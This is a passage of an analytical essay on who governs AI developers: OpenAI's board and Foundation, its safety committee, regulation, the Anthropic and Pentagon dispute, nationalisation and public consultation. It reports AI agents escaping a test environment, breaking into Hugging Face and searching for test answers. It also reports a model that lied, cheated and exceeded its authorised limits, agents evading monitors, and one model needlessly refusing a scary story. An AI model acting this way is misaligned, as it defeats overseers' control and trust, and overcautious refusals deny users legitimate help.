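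The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, the firm examined more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, finances or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning important backers or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Altman rejoined the board that month.

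OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the lawyers worked for the board that had replaced most of the directors under review. Toner gave a different account on a podcast in 2024, saying the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. The two accounts may be compatible, because directors could think every product safe and still conclude that they could not oversee safety through a chief executive they did not trust.

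Fried and Reiter see the episode as a case of guardians doing too much, but poor preparation explains it at least as well. The directors might have kept more support if they had explained their reasons and warned Microsoft. Even then, they would have been asking employees to risk a lucrative share sale because of a judgement made by only four people.

### How two attorneys general kept the charity in control

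In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would instead spend its money on causes such as health care and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review two months earlier, after news of the plan emerged. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the beneficiaries she represents are all of humanity, so she was also bargaining for the Kenyan patient.

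Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Their power to sue gave OpenAI a strong reason to settle before it sought more investment. In May 2025, after they intervened, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI made 20 concessions after several more months of bargaining. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that these would ensure that safety came first and that charitable assets served their intended purpose. On 28 October 2025, Jennings formally declined to object.

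The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about a quarter of the shares in a new public benefit corporation. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' profits. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, compares the new structure with the earlier one and with the first restructuring plan in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

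| | Before the restructuring | First plan (December 2024) | Terms agreed (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit manages it | The business runs itself | The Foundation appoints its directors and can halt releases |
| Mission and profit | The mission comes first | Directors balance the two at best | Only the mission counts on safety and security, and directors balance elsewhere |
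| What the attorneys general oversee | The nonprofit's control of the business | Almost nothing that the business does | The Foundation's use of its powers, and the 20 concessions |
| Who governs AGI once it exists | The nonprofit | The business | The business, subject to the Foundation's powers |

Not For Private Gain judged the terms much better than the first plan but significantly worse than the old structure. Oversight may have grown stronger in one respect. Senior executives must now be available to meet staff of the attorneys general at least every quarter, and OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before any deal that would weaken the Foundation's rights.

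### The Foundation's powers on paper

Only the Foundation can appoint directors of the business, through a special class of shares called Class N. It can also dismiss them, but so can shareholders, by a two-thirds vote. If the Foundation voted its original 26% against a dismissal, the other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of the remaining 74%. Shareholders also cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Investors who united could therefore dismiss a director for being cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

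Claims Journal (2026) explains that on most subjects OpenAI's directors decide how to weigh the public's interests against shareholders'. On safety and security, they may consider only the mission. If OpenAI had built the hospital-software model, its directors would have to ignore the billions a release would earn. They could still consider the new medicines, because those would benefit humanity.

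The rule's scope depends on what counts as safety and security. The attorneys general counted everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, but OpenAI has not published its own interpretation. Lobbying against a safety law, for example, may fall outside the rule.

The board's ability to restrain OpenAI also depends on the wording of the mission. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest tax filing left out the word "safely", which every earlier filing had contained. A director who wants a quick release can now argue more easily that the mission favours it. But the business must also follow the OpenAI Charter, whose principles include long-term safety. The Charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise does not legally bind the business, because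 it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

The committee is the most direct check. It belongs to the Foundation's board, oversees how the business develops and deploys models, and can demand safeguards or stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable veto. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, does not sit on the board of the business but can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. A contract and an internal document from September 2024 contain the details of the committee's authority, but OpenAI has published neither.

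The overlap between the two boards weakens these powers. At the start of September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. In a vote on whether to remove the company's directors, nine of the ten would therefore be judging themselves. Directors who serve on both boards know more about the business than outsiders would. But on any question other than safety and security, they must remember whether they are acting as charity directors, with a duty to the mission, or as company directors, with a duty to balance interests.

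Several directors also have commercial reasons to want OpenAI to grow. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and three other directors run companies that are OpenAI customers. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Foundation has a large financial stake in the company it is supposed to restrain. It will receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

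### Two formal delays

Kolter testified about the committee's record in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk challenging its change from a charity into a business. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, that it had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

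The case did not change who controls OpenAI. In September the Foundation still held its special shares, the committee still had its powers and Altman still ran the business.

Kolter's testimony is the clearest evidence that the committee uses its authority. It does not show that the committee has ever overruled managers determined to go ahead, because he did not say which models it delayed, for how long or why. Managers may not have resisted because they respect the committee's decisions, or because it has only asked for delays that mattered little to the company.

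### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents found a way out and searched for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Not For Private Gain's assessment describe a series of missed warnings.

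| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet | The significance of this did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests | They advised that it was not necessary to stop the tests |
| 4 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal server | Staff patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
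| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | Staff connected it to OpenAI's agents on 20 July |

It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about these warnings before the attack. When OpenAI (2026) admitted its part on 21 July, it said the committee was overseeing the review and getting regular briefings from staff on new security controls. In its longer account in August, the company blamed weak escalation, among other things, but did not mention the committee.

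The committee's best-known power, halting a release, would not have helped here because OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the attack. The danger came from testing, and the committee could have reduced it only by using its broader authority over how OpenAI develops models. For instance, it could have required OpenAI to run its automated monitors during hacking tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

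But the committee needed to know that there was a problem, and a right to information does not help much when the people who must provide it have not put it together themselves. If the leaders handling a security incident had not grasped what another team saw in May, a few part-time directors had little chance of hearing about it.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules on which concerns staff must escalate, who can stop a test and who can approve its restart. It also paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. These steps were costly, but OpenAI has not said whether the committee ordered any of them. If the committee had to approve restarting tests after a serious incident, it could veto the restart at a point that proved dangerous in July.

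### The model that OpenAI shelved

In late September OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Geo News (2026) reports in *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* that internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within its authorised limits and report its own actions accurately. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, so the decision probably cost it sales.

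OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is a good example of restraint, but the public evidence does not connect it to the charity. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, says it seems to have been OpenAI's alone. He approves of the decision but thinks a private company should not be the one to make it.

The committee may have influenced OpenAI without taking any action. It has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. Managers who expect the committee to refuse a model have a reason to withdraw it first and avoid the embarrassment. Outsiders would need the committee's records to tell whether managers withdrew a model for this reason or out of their own caution.

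### What outsiders can check

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 commitments that OpenAI had made to the attorneys general. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with another eight because nothing public suggested otherwise. It saw possible breaches of three: the mission-only rule, the duty to give the Foundation enough staff and resources, and the promise that most of the company's directors will be independent. Of the remaining four, one was partly met, one was uncertain and two were not yet due.

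The coalition is a campaigner rather than a neutral judge, and its doubts about the mission-only rule rest largely on the Hugging Face attack. Bad safety decisions do not prove that directors were thinking about profit. But the grades are also evidence about disclosure, whatever the coalition's opinions. A year after the deal, informed critics could confirm only a quarter of the commitments.

It is more specific about staff, complaining that the Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, had no chief executive and had no employees publicly assigned to overseeing the business. Taylor's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* partly answers this. He said the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. Safety researchers do need to work where the models are, but the committee's job is to check their employer's decisions.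 Without its own staff, it must rely on the business for both the evidence and the analysis.

The assessment also criticises the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for deciding when a model is safe enough. OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so it did not mention the committee's agreed power to stop a release. The framework was supposed to set out safeguards for models with "critical" abilities before any model reached that level. In August OpenAI decided that its Astra models might already have critical hacking skills, but it had not yet written those safeguards.

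OpenAI has responded to some of these problems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework and kept many Astra training and testing jobs paused until they met stricter security rules. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI denies a report that it disbanded the team responsible for catastrophic risks. The company still launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, presumably with the approval of the committee, which has the final say.

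### New expertise and frightened staff

On 9 September, after the assessment, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. At OpenAI, he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's judgements. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable.

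Christiano's appointment gives the committee expertise that Anthropic's trust lacks, and a member with strong reasons to use the veto. It also fulfilled OpenAI's promise to have a second Foundation director who does not sit on the board of the business. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the 11 directors still serve on both boards. Christiano wants people to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

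The committee's other possible source of information is the staff. In October three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee and two other advisory bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts. Two of the three dismissed researchers had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI defended the dismissals, alleging a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

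The dismissals are hard to judge from outside, but their effect on the committee does not depend on who was right. Employees saw the warning signs in May, weeks before the attack. If people in their position now hesitate to report what they see, the committee will depend even more on what managers choose to tell it.

Independent assessors could help to fill the gap. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began in November to let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Because OpenAI invited them, these assessors are a weaker source of information for the committee than inspectors it had hired itself. They would be a stronger source if they reported directly to the committee.

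The public was also supposed to get a report at least once a year on OpenAI's progress towards its mission. The first year ended on 28 October 2026, but no report appears to have come out by early December. Such a report would be the obvious place to say which releases the committee delayed and what it knew about the warnings before July.

### Whether the committee could win a dispute

The directors in 2023 had almost unlimited legal power but too little leverage. The committee has a narrower power that may be easier to defend. When it halts a release, employees keep their jobs and their chief executive, and the company can try again with a safer version. Few employees would resign over a delay of a few weeks, but more might if the committee held back a model for a year while competitors sold similar ones. The committee is not known to have attempted this.

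It also has allies that the 2023 board lacked, because the attorneys general can take the Foundation's directors to court if they let commercial interests override the mission. A director can now tell angry investors that the law forbids her to consider their money. In November the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* named the Foundation, as well as the business, as a defendant in the state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. Directors therefore have reason to fear the consequences of being too lax as well as of being too cautious.

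A share listing, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner, would change that balance, though the Foundation would formally keep control. Investors could not simply vote the Foundation out, because the business needs its written approval to create other shares that can elect directors, to issue more Class N shares or to change the business's charter in ways that harm the Foundation's rights.

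The approval would have to come from a board on which nine of 11 members also direct the business. The 21 days' notice to the attorneys general is therefore an important safeguard, because it gives someone outside OpenAI time to object. The committee's veto is less certain because it rests on a contract whose terms are secret. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's rights would continue after a listing.

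Going public could help the committee, because OpenAI would probably have to disclose the committee's contract, just as Anthropic had to file its trust agreement before it sold shares. But OpenAI's employees would then own shares they could sell on any trading day, and everyone could see how much a halted release had cost them. In 2023 the prospect of a single share sale helped turn the staff against the board.

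## What elected governments and voters have been able to impose

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI because a charity controlled it. They don't have that leverage over Anthropic, Google or Meta. To restrain those companies, elected governments have to use the same tools they use with any business: laws, lawsuits, their own purchases, local planning votes and, at the extreme, public ownership. If these tools already work, the democratic account of legitimate control may not require new institutions.

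### Disclosure and safety laws

Two of the most important laws are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the strictest duties | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, by companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | General-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
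| Before release | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Test the model, reduce serious risks and protect it from theft |
| After a serious incident | Tell the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Tell the EU's AI Office without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
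| Power to stop a release | None | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

SB 53 mostly holds companies to their own promises. Each developer writes a safety framework, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. But the developer can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The company that built the hospital-software model could therefore disclose that the model endangers patients and release it anyway. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

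The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53. A developer must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The law also covers some models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, though whether that provision applied is arguable. A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and Hugging Face shut down the intrusion on its own days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's tests, according to KQED.

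The European law is much stronger. For a company with $30 billion in yearly sales, a 3% fine would be $900 million, or 900 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission's power to restrict a model is also the closest thing in these laws to an outside veto on releases. The Commission gained that power over general-purpose models only in August 2026, so it is largely unproven.

The Act generally exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped at that stage. A company can also keep a model out of Europe, but European hospitals would still be at risk from anyone who used it elsewhere.

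Companies can also challenge such laws in court. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a different California law, which makes developers disclose what data they trained their models on. xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

### California's suit against OpenAI

Where safety laws have gaps, governments can use older, more general laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. A public nuisance is conduct that endangers or obstructs a whole community, such as polluting a river.

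The California Attorney General alleges that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. He also accuses the company of misleading the public by claiming to keep these tests under strict control. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He says the company has refused to give details of all these incidents and has answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

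Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also asking for civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation under the unfair-competition law, so the total depends heavily on what the judge counts as a violation. If the judge counted 80 incidents, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted every Californian the company had misled, and there were 10 million of them, the maximum would be $25 billion.

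OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published detailed reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The case is at an early stage, and no court has tested the allegations.

A public nuisance case could take a long time. Local governments in California began one in 2000 against companies that had sold lead paint. They won, but the companies did not agree to the final $305 million settlement until 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner if the danger is urgent enough, but Bonta would have to persuade the court that it is.

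Other states are also putting pressure on OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Sam Altman personally in June over the safety of ChatGPT, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states jointly demanded more openness from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama then issued its own subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). These officials come from both parties, so a company can't avoid their scrutiny by pleasing only one party.

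Lawsuits usually come after the harm, but an order to make testing safer would also help prevent future attacks. It would protect the Kenyan patient as well as Californians, since OpenAI's agents can reach computers anywhere. However, Bonta could drop the case without asking the patient.

### What the Department of War wanted from Anthropic

Governments can also set conditions on what they buy. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used this power to demand fewer limits on AI.

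According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department told the company to drop its restrictions on Claude's use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them, but would not allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

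Anthropic defended the limit on weapons by saying that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. It also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing laws were not written to address. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security and declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of sensitive government systems. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

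Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Before he did, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* pointed out that the government had never publicly used one of these laws against a company and had publicly used the other only once, against a Swiss firm with Russian ties.

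The wider boycott threatened Anthropic much more than losing the department as a customer did. Its main agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company told the court that the government's measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence against this.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

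| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Did Anthropic pose such a risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish it for its opinions? | Yes | No |
| Result | Overturned one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the boycott | Upheld the other designation, which keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain |

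In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI. The department had justified the designation with a four-page memorandum, in which an official suggested that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But the company could not see, alter or shut down a model once the department was using it. The day after the designation, the same official told Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with his claim that Anthropic was a hostile company.

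Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), was less worried about sabotage than about the limits Anthropic had deliberately built into Claude, which had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. Katsas held that the department could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work when needed, and that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

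The different wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement, because it is easier to show that "any person" might interfere with a system than that "an adversary" might. The wording does not explain why the judges disagreed about retaliation. The vote in Washington was 2–1, and the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

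Neither ruling is necessarily final. The government had already appealed a temporary order that Lin issued in March (Anthropic, 2026, in a brief). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The department had planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

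### Defiance or protection from retaliation

On one reading, a company defied an elected government. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Americans elected Trump but can't vote out Amodei, who runs Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's agenda, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of technology the military depends on.

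On the other reading, the law protected a company from a government that wanted to punish it. Lin did not order the department to keep buying Claude, and nobody disputed the department's right to choose another supplier. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many suppliers to choose from, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the breakdown.

Each reading fits some of what the government did. An elected government should be able to set the terms of its purchases, and a supplier that rejects those terms can expect to lose the contract. This authority does not justify telling thousands of other companies to cut ties with the supplier. Under the democratic account, officials have authority only within the law, and Lin found that no law allowed Hegseth to order a boycott.

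Anthropic's refusal also mattered less because the department could buy from its rivals. If one company had a large lead in transformative AI, its terms of service could give it a veto over how the armed forces use AI. Congress could remove much of the problem by deciding whether the military may use AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance, so that neither the secretary nor the company would set the rule alone.

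The dispute may also affect how other companies behave. In a brief supporting Anthropic's request for a rehearing, a bipartisan group of former officials warned that the Washington ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). A developer that fears exclusion may stop insisting on safety limits in its contracts. Purchasing gives governments strong influence over developers, but the government in power may use it to push for less caution.

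### Votes on data centres

Local ballots give people a more direct say. On 3 November 2026 American voters decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them. According to the news organisation Capital B, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

The votes were about buildings that AI physically depends on. In a local election, unlike a public consultation run by a company, a developer can't choose who takes part or ignore a binding result. The voters would live near the buildings, so both the all-affected and the all-subjected principles support giving them a say.

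A town can refuse a data center, but this gives it no say over the AI that would have run there. The company can build in another county or country, perhaps in a poorer place that feels less able to turn down the money, and the finished model will still be available in the town that voted no. A local vote also cannot set safety standards for a model, delay its release or decide who shares in the profits.

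The results are also weak evidence of what voters think about AI itself. Opponents of data centres complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and would have said much the same about any large industrial site. If enough places refuse them, computing power may grow more slowly and cost more. That would hold back drug research as well as hacking tools, whereas a safety law can target the dangerous uses.

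### The case for nationalisation

Public ownership would be the most powerful tool. A government that owned an AI developer could appoint its managers and stop any test or release without going to court.

Supporters of a state laboratory can argue that it would let people who answer to voters make the decisions about a dangerous technology. Regulators have to get their information from the company, as Bonta's struggle over subpoenas shows, while an owner can open the files directly. A state laboratory would also have no private investors pressing for a quick release.

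Another reason is that governments could guard a model's weights better than most companies, because they have long experience of vetting staff and protecting secrets from foreign spies. The public would also own the profits, so Congress could spend or distribute them without having to tax a company that might hide or move them.

A president probably couldn't nationalise a developer without Congress. President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no authority to do so without congressional approval. A law would also give nationalisation a stronger democratic basis than a presidential order. Nationalisation would be expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to compensate the owners. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, Anthropic would cost about a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year.

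### The case against

Opponents worry most about a power grab. A president who wanted to use AI for mass surveillance would no longer need a company's agreement. Anthropic could refuse the department's terms and sue because it was independent, but the head of a state laboratory who refused would probably lose the job and might have no grounds to sue. The Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

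Foreigners would lose the small influence they can now have as shareholders. Bostrom points out that an American project would leave out about 96% of humanity. The Kenyan patient would depend entirely on the goodwill of a government she did not elect. Rival countries might see a state project as a weapons programme and speed up their own.

The third worry is secrecy. Security is one of the main arguments in favour, but the more tightly a government guards its AI, the fewer people can find out what it is doing. The Manhattan Project is a good test of how serious this is, because it was publicly owned and run under an elected president.

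The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, which Congress provided under vague headings in the military budget. It began in 1942, but officials did not brief the leaders of the House of Representatives until February 1944. Harry Truman, then a senator, led a committee investigating waste in war spending. When the committee began asking about a secret plant in Washington State in 1943, the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked him to leave it alone, and he did. Two years later, as president, Truman had to decide whether to use the bomb.

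Congress had the formal power to stop the Manhattan Project at any time by cutting off its money, but most members could not use that power because they did not know what they were funding. Scientists who had doubts also had little influence. In July 1945 about 70 of them signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb against Japan before offering it public terms of surrender, but the petition never reached him.

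Supporters of nationalisation can reply that this happened during a world war, and that Congress took control in 1946. It put atomic energy under a civilian commission and set up a joint committee of both houses, which the commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". Public ownership can therefore come with real oversight, although only a few legislators saw the secrets.

Oversight of AI may come too late if it starts after the main decisions. A law that nationalised a developer would need to create a similar committee from the start and give it the power to halt dangerous work. Without one, voters might know less about a state laboratory than about OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack became public within days because the victim announced it, but a government could have classified the incident.

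## Whether public consultation has changed company decisions

Since 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each consulted a thousand people or more about how AI should behave, though no law required them to. The answers have changed a few rules that shape what models say. There is no public evidence that any of these companies has let a consultation decide whether to release a model, how to test one or who sits on the company's board.

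### Grants and forums

OpenAI's first attempt at public consultation was Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme it launched in May 2023. It gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of learning what people want from AI. Some teams had members of the public discuss a question before giving their opinion, and others asked communities to look for harmful behaviour in models. OpenAI was free to ignore their findings. In January 2024 it formed a Collective Alignment team to continue the work. The news site OODA Loop reported that the team would collect public views on models' behaviour and build them into OpenAI's products.

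In one of Meta's Community Forums, held in October 2023, a representative sample of about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read background material, questioned experts and discussed in small groups how chatbots should treat their users. Meta treated the results as advice on its policies and products.

### How one statement reached Claude

In 2023, Anthropic trained a model on principles that came from the public. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to help govern new technology. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Participants had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trials without this filter had attracted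 spam. The filter improved the answers but left out people who pay little attention to AI, though AI may affect them just as much.

Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project removed any that were hateful, repetitive, off-topic or impossible to put into practice, which left 275.

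Three of the statements asked for AI that was accessible to people with disabilities, adapted to them and understood them. This is how they reached Claude:

1. Software divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. It then multiplied the proportion of one group that agreed with a statement by the proportion of the other. A statement needed a score of about 0.723. With 90% agreement in one group and 85% in the other, for example, it would score 0.765 and pass. With 95% and 70%, it would score 0.665 and fail.
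2. Researchers merged the three statements into one, so that repetition would not give the idea extra weight.
3. They reworded it as an instruction to choose the response "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". It became number 14 of the public's 75 principles.
4. Anthropic trained a small experimental model on those principles, which it calls a constitution.
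5. In March 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from this research, to the constitution of its commercial Claude 3 models.

Anthropic's use of a public consultation on Claude's constitution is the clearest known case of a consultation changing a leading AI product, but the change was small. Anthropic announced only one added principle, and Ovadya and colleagues also count one, although the Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) describes the new Claude as based on the public's constitution.

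The length of Anthropic's existing constitution limited how much the public could contribute. It contained 95 separate ideas, and the researchers set the cut-off so that the public's version would also contain 95, because they thought this would make training more likely to work. More than half of the 275 statements fell below the cut-off.

### The public's model and the company's

To see what difference the public's principles made, Anthropic trained a second model on its own constitution and kept everything else the same.

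| Measure | Public's model | Company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Test of knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2–3 percentage points lower for every political group | 2–3 percentage points higher |

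The ratings are Elo scores based on comparisons in which people picked the better of two models' answers. A 22-point gap means that people would prefer the company's model about 53% of the time. The gap in helpfulness is within the margin of error.

The public's model showed less bias, especially on disability, which fits the principle participants had added. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a shorter account of the project, calls the overall difference in bias "clear but small".

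The model that followed Americans' principles reflected their political opinions slightly less well than the company's model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public wanted impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion. But it was more likely to answer factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the company's model replied that it had no view. The public's model also refused to tell a scary story, which few participants are likely to have wanted. The refusal was probably because one principle called for the least scary response.

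The experiment may understate the effect of the public's principles. Anthropic trained both models on the same prompts, some of which had little to do with what the public had asked for, and nobody directly measured how well either model followed its constitution.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said it had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people and wanted much broader public input in future. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives the results of a survey of similar size, which did lead to changes.

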